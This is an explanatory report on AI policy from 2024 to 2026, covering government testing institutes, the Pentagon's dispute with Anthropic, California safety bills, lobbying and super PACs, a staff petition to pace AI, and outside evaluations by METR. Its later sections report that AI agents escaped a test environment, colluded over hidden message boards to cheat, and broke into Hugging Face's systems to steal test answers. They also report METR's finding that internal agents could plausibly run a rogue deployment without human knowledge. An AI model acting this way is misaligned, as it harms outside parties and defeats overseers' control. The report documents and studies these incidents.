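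Technical weakness can't be the whole explanation either, because OpenAI gave the EU access to its own cybersecurity model in May. That month Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. In late May it offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its model, and the two sides spent more than three months negotiating. One open question was how much Anthropic could see of European systems while ENISA used the model. British officials had faced a similar problem in 2023 and solved it by getting companies to agree not to log the tests.

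The US government was a further obstacle. StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială* relays a CNBC report in which people close to the talks said that the government had to approve the EU's access and at first opposed sharing the model with foreign governments, in order to preserve an American lead. By September ENISA was testing a later model, Mythos 5, but did not have the newest version, Mythos 5.1. Britain's skill and good relations had brought it early access to a previous model, but a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that UK AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 either. Business Standard carried the Bloomberg story as *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

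### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, but removed him after four days and appointed Chris Fall instead. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

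According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, The Washington Post reported that the White House had Burns removed after realising that he used to work for Anthropic. The Hill also attributed his removal to his ties to the company. The Wall Street Journal reported only that some officials felt the request to resign came from the administration's feud with Anthropic. These reports differ from the official account but don't contradict it, since the department could have moved in a different direction because the White House told it to.

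The reported reason looks more like hostility to one company than a general concern about conflicts of interest. A government can have good reasons to keep a developer's former employee from judging that developer's models, and many experts on auditing favour a cooling-off period. But Burns had also worked at OpenAI, which should have raised the same concern, and none of these reports mentions an objection to that. The reported reason also sets a difficult precedent for recruitment, because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a company that makes them, and they can't know which company will be out of favour next.

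Fall resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that, according to a Commerce official, his appointment had always been temporary and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head and still held both posts in November. CAISI thus had three leaders between April and July, while other parts of the government were deciding how much of its work to take over.

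### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The feud had begun over Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic was the first developer to put frontier models on classified government networks. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain.

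Hegseth then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under laws that protect military systems from enemy sabotage and infiltration. No American company had publicly received this label before, according to a Reuters story that Newsmax published as *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

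Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. One law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. In March a federal judge in California blocked the designation under that law and said the Pentagon appeared to have retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In August the court set the designation aside, ruling that a company that enforces its contract terms in good faith is not doing what the law describes.

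The other law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives do not matter. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not because of Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, and two days later Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s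 Case Next?*, 2026).

The Pentagon has reason to worry if the supplier of software it relies on decides which lawful orders the software will carry out. But the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from another supplier, and Anthropic argued that the designation went further by branding it a threat to national security. The court answered that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have been just as damaging, and noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion.

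None of this concerned testing, and Anthropic's relationship with CAISI continued. But CAISI's agreements are voluntary, and they are evidence of cooperation only to the extent that companies can refuse them. After February 2026, a developer thinking of refusing a request from CAISI had to consider what had happened to Anthropic when it refused another part of the government. CAISI's findings on Claude also became harder to interpret, because a reader could take a critical report as part of the feud or wonder whether staff had toned down a favourable comparison to avoid annoying the White House.

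### Does a security remit protect an institute?

People who welcomed the new focus could argue that it helps an institute avoid closure. Few politicians oppose work to prevent biological weapons, whereas many in Washington had come to associate "AI safety" with censorship and regulation. The American record partly supports this argument. The Trump administration inherited an institute that grew out of an order by President Biden. It criticised what the institute had stood for, but kept it and let it sign up three more developers. Supporters could also point to Britain, where the institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government.

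In the United States, however, the remit did more to protect the testing than the institute itself. Mythos led the White House to see frontier models as a matter of national security, and officials with a stronger claim to that subject then wanted control of it. A national security memo in June named security officials, but not CAISI, in its section on AI threats. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* noted that the White House had also not named CAISI as a participant in Gold Eagle, its new clearinghouse for software flaws. As a civilian office with $10 million a year, CAISI was badly placed to compete with security officials for control. It had been able to share its findings with outside researchers, which intelligence agencies generally can't do, but officials had told it to stop.

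Critics of the security remit worry that it cuts an institute off from civil society. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) that the British government was turning its attention to military and security uses of AI, which carry serious risks themselves. An institute that works closely with the Defence Ministry may find it hard to criticise those uses. Someone denied benefits because of a biased program also now has little reason to approach UK AISI, which has said that bias is not its focus.

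Despite this isolation, both institutes kept their ties to nonprofits with technical skills. CAISI has its research agreement with OpenMined, and UK AISI is among METR's donors. Groups that work on civil liberties or discrimination have less to offer a laboratory that tests for cyberattacks, and they have had to request information as outsiders. For example, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to the White House in September 2026 asking it to publish its framework for reviewing new models, which was still confidential.

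The British case suggests that an institute with a security remit can still publish its findings. UK AISI took on much the same subjects as CAISI and worked as closely with its country's security agencies, yet it published detailed results on the most sensitive model of the year and described the limits of its tests. The two institutes differ more in political position and funding than in remit. Nobody has reported that British ministers removed UK AISI's head over a former employer or ordered the institute to stop publishing, and it has several times CAISI's funding.

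A statute might protect CAISI better than its focus on national security has. Lutnick could rename and redirect it by announcement because it had no statute of its own. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill that would establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A later commerce secretary would then need Congress to abolish it, though the law alone might not stop the White House from choosing its director or keeping its reports private.

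## 2024 to 2026: the political contest between developers and advocacy groups

Because developers can refuse voluntary tests but must obey laws, advocacy groups have put much of their effort into legislation and elections. These contests are mostly zero-sum, since a bill passes or fails and only one candidate wins the seat. Developers disagreed with one another from the start, so the contest was not simply between companies and critics. By 2026, the two largest AI campaign funds each had links to a different developer.

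### SB 1047 and the split among developers

The first major dispute was over SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer over a "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Advocacy groups helped write the bill. Encode, a small policy nonprofit, says it "played a key role", and the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety was another sponsor.

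According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, almost everyone in Silicon Valley took a position on the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI, and that a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Meta, which publishes the weights of many of its models, worried about being held liable for what other people did with them.

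Anthropic instead offered its support in July on condition that Wiener drop a proposed state agency and most penalties for conduct that had not yet caused harm. Wiener accepted many of its changes. Dario Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Elon Musk, who owned a rival developer, said the state should probably pass the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of developers also urged Newsom to sign it, including some from companies that were lobbying against it.

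The legislature passed SB 1047 in August, and Newsom vetoed it in September. He said that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of using cost to measure danger, but it is at least as good a reason for a broader law as for no law.

The amendments were the only part of this contest that could benefit both sides. Anthropic got a bill it could accept, and the sponsors got a cautious endorsement from a leading developer. But the amendments also weakened enforcement, and the endorsement did not persuade the governor.

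### SB 53, a law some developers accepted

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of scholars for advice. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* favoured disclosure by developers and outside scrutiny. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly applies to | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
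| Main duties | Follow a safety plan; be able to shut the model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents to the state |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training | $1 million |
| Anthropic | Cautious support after amendments | Support |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Disputed |
| Outcome | Vetoed | Signed |

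The leading developers could accept SB 53 more easily because most already published safety frameworks. The law made this voluntary practice mandatory, so a company that had kept its promises faced little extra cost. For a model whose computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fine for a first violation also fell from $10 million under the earlier bill to $1 million. Advocates got a much weaker law than the bill they had lost, but it was the first of its kind in the United States.

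OpenAI's position on the bill is still in dispute. Kwon said the company "did not oppose SB53" and had only sent comments on harmonising it with other standards. Field (2025) writes in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an investigation for The Verge, that OpenAI publicly fought the legislation. Both descriptions have some basis. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they followed certain federal or European arrangements. California would still have had a law, but the largest developers could have avoided much of it.

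SB 53 let outside groups check a company's conduct against its published promises. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released a new coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). By August OpenAI was asking California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Its models had by then broken into another company's systems, which made a preference for light rules harder to defend.

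### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

On 19 August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, a man brought two 15-page subpoenas demanding documents to Tyler Johnston's home. One was addressed to Johnston and the other to The Midas Project, an organisation that monitors AI companies. Johnston was its founder and only employee, and it had co-published *The OpenAI Files*, a long critical report.

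OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits as part of its defence against Elon Musk, who had sued to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit company. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven recipients, all of which had criticised OpenAI. They included Encode; the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI; and the San Francisco Foundation, a charity that wanted OpenAI's charitable assets protected.

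OpenAI's subpoenas covered far more than whether Musk had funded these groups. The company asked The Midas Project for the name of every funder, with dates and amounts, and for all its documents about OpenAI's structure and governance. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, it also demanded Johnston's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. It asked Encode for everything it had on SB 53 and the bill's potential effect on OpenAI. Another group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, reportedly received a similar request about SB 1047.

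Kwon wrote in reply that Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case opposing OpenAI's restructuring, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He said the other groups had also seemed to oppose the restructuring and might in theory have had Musk's backing. He added that using a sheriff's deputy to deliver a subpoena is standard procedure.

OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk, a rival who was suing it, was also funding its critics. He had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Johnston said he would gladly have answered that question, and noted that his group's public tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 for the year. But the suspicion about Musk does not explain why OpenAI needed Encode's documents about a state bill. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Verge it was "really hard" to see how the inquiry was relevant to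 the lawsuit. Even Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, took what he called a possible risk to his whole career by writing publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

The groups described several burdens. Encode had three staff members, and volunteer lawyers saved it thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was at dinner when the deputy arrived. In an interview quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #15*, he recalled thinking "Wow, they're really doing this". Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer refused, at least one of them because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He called this "another way of constraining speech". *The OpenAI Files* also relied on confidential conversations with former employees, and if Johnston had handed over everything OpenAI asked for, the company would have learned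 who had talked. That would have given people who had once risked their shares by criticising the company another reason to keep quiet.

Lawyers told Johnston that OpenAI's requests were unreasonable and that he did not have to produce every document. The court also had doubts about the breadth of the company's inquiries. In late August, a magistrate judge blocked further inquiries into Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy OpenAI and any role Meta had played in it, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). The ruling did not resolve the subpoenas to the nonprofits.

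Musk lost his case against OpenAI in May 2026, when a jury took about 90 minutes to find that he had sued too late, as the Bulgarian newspaper Сега reported in *Мъск загуби делото срещу OpenAI*. His lawyer planned to appeal. Because the verdict was based on timing, it did not settle who had funded OpenAI's critics.

### The super PACs

The contest moved to Congress in the 2026 midterm elections. American companies and rich individuals can give unlimited sums to a super PAC, a political committee that campaigns for or against candidates but may not coordinate its spending with them.

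Leading the Future, a network of such committees, began in August 2025. It favours light federal regulation in place of state laws. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), $100 million of its money was tied to Andreessen Horowitz, which holds a large stake in OpenAI, and $25 million came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive it.

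The rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Anthropic had given it $20 million by June 2026. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later put the total raised by Public First Action, part of the network, at $80 million, with half from Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI both stress that the groups are independent of them. Anthropic's link is more direct because the company itself gave the money, while OpenAI's is through its president and an investor.

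| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on the Alex Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated story published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Leading the Future has the higher win rate, with 85% of its candidates elected against 59% for Public First. But it backed many politicians in safe seats who would have won anyway, and many of them had no clear record on AI. Supporting likely winners helps a donor gain access to them more than it changes election results.

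Both networks also spent mainly on primaries, where a party chooses its candidate and a large advertising budget has more effect. According to an analysis by The Intercept, reported in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), their combined spending on primaries stood at $50.7 million shortly before the election. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

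The advertisements seldom mentioned AI. One praised a Utah Republican by quoting President Trump, and another, aimed at Oregon Democrats, described their representative as standing up to drug companies. A victory for one of these candidates therefore shows little about what voters think of AI regulation.

Bores was an exception, because both networks chose his race for its connection to AI. As a state legislator he had written New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future helped to defeat him in a Democratic primary in June although Public First spent nearly twice as much on his behalf. But the victory also mobilised safety advocates, and after protests from OpenAI's employees Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million. Outside campaigners rarely manage to cut off their opponents' funding in this way.

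The November results went better for the advocates. Voters elected Wiener, who wrote both California bills, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Public First had moved $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). NDTV Profit puts the spending at $4.1 million. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting the governor-elect, Byron Donalds, who then endorsed state rules that the group's funders oppose.

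Money was probably not the main reason for these results. Democrats won widely, many after campaigning against data centres and technology billionaires, and two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Candidates who wanted regulation therefore held a popular position with or without Public First's help.

Winning seats also does not guarantee passing a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. The group's donors can get most of what they want from Congress if it passes nothing, unless they also want federal law to override state law. Public First needs majorities in both chambers and the president's signature to enact the laws it wants.

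Public First is an awkward ally for independent groups because its largest donor, Anthropic, is a developer. It can afford to fight OpenAI's president and his associates, but it would find it hard to campaign for a rule that Anthropic strongly opposed. Groups such as The Midas Project have no company's interests to protect, but they also have hardly any money.

### Is safety advocacy a bid for regulatory capture?

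Opponents of regulation explain this alliance with an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed that laws against selling alcohol were supported both by Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and by bootleggers, who made money when legal shops had to close. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI. He argued that the Baptists were people who sincerely feared the technology, and the bootleggers were the heads of large AI companies, who would profit from rules that kept out newcomers.

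In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he thought were damaging startups. Vice President JD Vance said in September 2026 that frontier companies' requests for regulation felt like "a Trojan horse", according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

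Rules can work this way. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on compliance, while a startup with $20 million spends 50%. The large developer might welcome the law because it would harm a possible competitor much more.

Amodei replied that SB 53 spares startups. Its main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, where the same $10 million would be 2%. He added that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company would gain nothing by hurting them. A sceptic could answer that legislators may lower the threshold later. But Sacks's argument is also hard to reconcile with the record of SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta all lobbied against that bill, which would be strange if it favoured the largest companies.

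The charge also does not fit advocacy groups such as Encode, which sell nothing and gain no customers when a startup fails. Such groups can still serve a company's interests without intending to, and some of the field's largest donors have held shares in Anthropic, which is a reason to examine the particular rule a group proposes. Requiring developers to publish a safety plan does little to keep anyone out of the market, but requiring a licence to train models, as Sam Altman suggested to Congress in 2023, could do a great deal.

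The worry was more plausible for a plan that Demis Hassabis took to the White House in 2026. He proposed an industry-funded standards body, similar to the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Musk separately told Trump that they were concerned about who would be chosen for it, and that it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set it up. All three had commercial reasons to keep their rivals from writing the rules, though they could also have been right about the danger.

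Sacks's investment firm held stakes in Musk's SpaceX and in many AI startups, and ethics officials had required it to sell only some of its AI holdings. Some colleagues in the administration privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. In May 2026, by then in a different advisory post, he persuaded Trump in a last-minute call to scrap a planned order for longer government reviews of new models. Trump later signed a slimmer version. None of this refutes what Sacks said about Anthropic, but an industry can also capture policy by blocking regulation.

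Experts on AI policy seem to consider that the greater danger. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 of them about capture in the United States. They asked what outcomes would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts worried mostly about an absence of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals too heavily over others. They named these channels most often:

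| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems policymakers discuss) | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture (influence over researchers, for example through funding) | 10 |
| Information management (controlling what policymakers get to know) | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status (officials defer to prestigious people and companies) | 7 |
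| Media capture | 7 |

The counts record how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often companies use it or whether it works. With 17 interviews, the difference between 10 and 9 means nothing. Still, lobbying disclosures would miss the channel that experts mentioned most. This result also partly supports the critics of safety groups, because a developer that persuades politicians to think about future catastrophes may draw their attention away from harms its products cause today. The study predates the super PACs, which would probably have raised the count for advocacy.

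### Employees and the petition to "pace" AI

Staff had already spoken out in the 2024 letter on the right to warn and in the appeal for SB 1047. Their largest effort was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier companies released on 28 July 2026. They wrote that developers believed they might be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on governance tools and technology that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" such automated research.

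The request was for the option to pause, not for an immediate pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said many of the signatories he had talked to wanted only that option, with a third party to support it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Verification matters because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and without verification it cannot know whether they have slowed down too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this as a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between a firm and its regulator.

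The list had more than 1,000 names on the first day and soon passed 1,200. It included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a rough count by company from the first day:

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
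| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The staff totals came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are approximate. The signatories were a small but senior minority of staff, and about half of them worked for the developer most associated with safety. Musk's xAI was notably absent. Mowshowitz later quoted a count of 1,386 from Jasmine Wang, a signatory whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn.

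Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Less than a year after accusing OpenAI of intimidation, Encode was working with hundreds of OpenAI's employees on a text that the company later supported. Encode and OpenAI still disagreed about much else, but neither wanted to be exposed to the risks taken by the least careful developer.

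Careful wording made the agreement possible but hid differences. Achiam signed but hoped the governance tools would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to another developer, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved.

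The request had become more urgent after an accident that OpenAI disclosed a week earlier. Two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI now said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic also supported the petition. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. Endorsing the statement required little of a company, since it committed nobody to slow down.

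In September Amodei went further, saying that Anthropic and its rivals must slow down. He asked the government for a waiver from antitrust law, which can forbid competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitments, and Musk also agreed with the call. Trump rejected it two days later. He allowed that guardrails were possible but said that "negative forces" were raising things "that won't happen", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Trump's main argument was the race with China. The petitioners had tried to meet that objection by asking for an international effort, but that effort needed his support.

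Trump also wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said the only regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". But his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and other officials had been meeting almost daily to consider guardrails. They complained that company heads gave them conflicting advice and then called Trump directly. On 29 September the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

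## January to August 2026: evaluators see more, on the developers' terms

While developers and advocacy groups fought over laws that might force companies to be more open, several companies voluntarily gave evaluators more access. METR, whose staff had tested GPT-4 with very little access, now saw internal models, private documents and eventually the records of a serious accident. The contract for each piece of work determined what METR could publish.

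A review from autumn 2025 shows the terms evaluators worked under before this period. OpenAI had run experiments to find out whether a malicious user could make gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, dangerous by retraining it. METR reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI provided guidelines on which recommendations were in scope. METR (2025) stated that a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its public summary to OpenAI for approval.

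### The Frontier Risk Report

Developers use AI agents for their own research and programming, often before the public can use the same models. METR had argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before its release, so a test just before launch may come too late. In February 2026 it began a trial assessment of the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment covered the period from 16 February to 16 March at each company, whether or not a launch was near, and METR intended to repeat it regularly.

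According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the procedure went like this:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text.
2. Each company also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
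4. Each company decided which of its unpublished facts METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote one public report on all four and sent them a draft a week before publication.

The companies could comment on the draft, and METR made minor edits in response, but they had no right to approve or block it. These terms were better than the previous autumn's. With this freedom, METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Few developers would volunteer this about themselves. METR did not think the agents could yet make such a deployment highly resistant to security measures, but it expected them to get much better at this within months.

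METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this trial the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risk from AI development so far. That may well be right, since there had been few comparable assessments. But METR also wrote that it had not designed the trial to provide "robust accountability", and gave several reasons.

Most importantly, until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw for any reason without METR telling anyone. The private report came before that approval, so a company could read METR's assessment and then withdraw. No company could veto the public report, but each had something close to a veto over its own part in it. The four named companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether any others took part and withdrew.

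Companies could also demand redactions before publication. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgment. The companies removed a number of interesting supporting details that the report does not mention. The report opens by stating that, apart from the redactions it notes, nothing important to the conclusions is missing. Readers who trust METR's judgment can take some reassurance from this, but they learn little about how much the companies removed.

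Finally, METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. METR discloses these omissions as an effect of its need for good working relationships with companies, though any careful author would drop a claim that wouldn't stand up. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety. Customers and legislators would find such comparisons especially useful, and without them the report could do little to start the "race to the top" that supporters of outside testing hope for.

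One reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator". This is probably true of any single company at any given time, though developers also need outside evaluations. The lenient terms may have helped persuade Meta to take part, since it still had no testing agreement with CAISI in May. The public might have learned less from a stricter assessment with fewer participants.

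### A miscounted survey at Anthropic

METR's other publication that May criticised a report Anthropic had published in February 2026 on the risks of its own models. One section of the report argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The fear is that a model able to replace researchers could greatly speed up dangerous work, including the building of more powerful AI.

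Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that they could no longer show whether it met the company's threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead, whose key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five people first gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly said this. The accurate result was 15 people who thought it unlikely and one missing answer.

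METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) raises more serious problems with the survey. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have answered "unlikely", although a 40% chance is not "very low". The form also hinted at the expected answer by describing the abilities as ones "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could skew the results towards lower risk, though METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard.

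METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only whether the model could fully automate AI research, when a model that ran every experiment while humans chose the direction might still accelerate progress enormously. METR eventually agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly for reasons Anthropic had not given. METR's own tests showed that the model fell short, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence.

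METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. By 27 April it had written two reviews, one of the existing text and one of the revision it expected Anthropic to make in response. Both include METR's main objection, that the survey could not support the conclusion, but the second omits the complaint about the missing answer and a minor one. METR published both reviews and recommended the original. The expected correction was modest, affecting one of 16 answers, but ordinary readers could not have prompted it because the error was visible only in material Anthropic had not published.

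Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review but did not use it, and it removed nothing. It had also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, which made the veto harder to use because people would have asked why the review never appeared. Under the terms of the Frontier Risk Report, developers had no veto but could withdraw without the public knowing. An evaluator is best protected if the developer can neither block its report nor hide that the evaluation took place.

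### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It ran tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, mostly about how to cheat, and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. After OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible, it announced that it would work with METR on an outside assessment of their behaviour, The Decoder reported.

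On 28 July METR published its view of what an investigation of such an incident should cover. It reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day, and three people began work at the company that evening: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in detail.

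OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the team read dated from 7 July or later. The end date made sense for an inquiry into Hugging Face, because the agents lost access to its systems that day. But OpenAI said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and that they compromised its own systems after 13 July, and the team could not examine either. It also could not investigate whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else, although OpenAI had said that credentials on four other platforms were compromised.

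The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the nature of ExploitGym contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last one. The company had some interest in the answer, since a badly designed test would reduce its share of the blame, but the question was fair. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

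The team could study the agents' conduct closely, but its scope left out three subjects from METR's July proposal: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and what might correct it. The scope also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

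#### The late data

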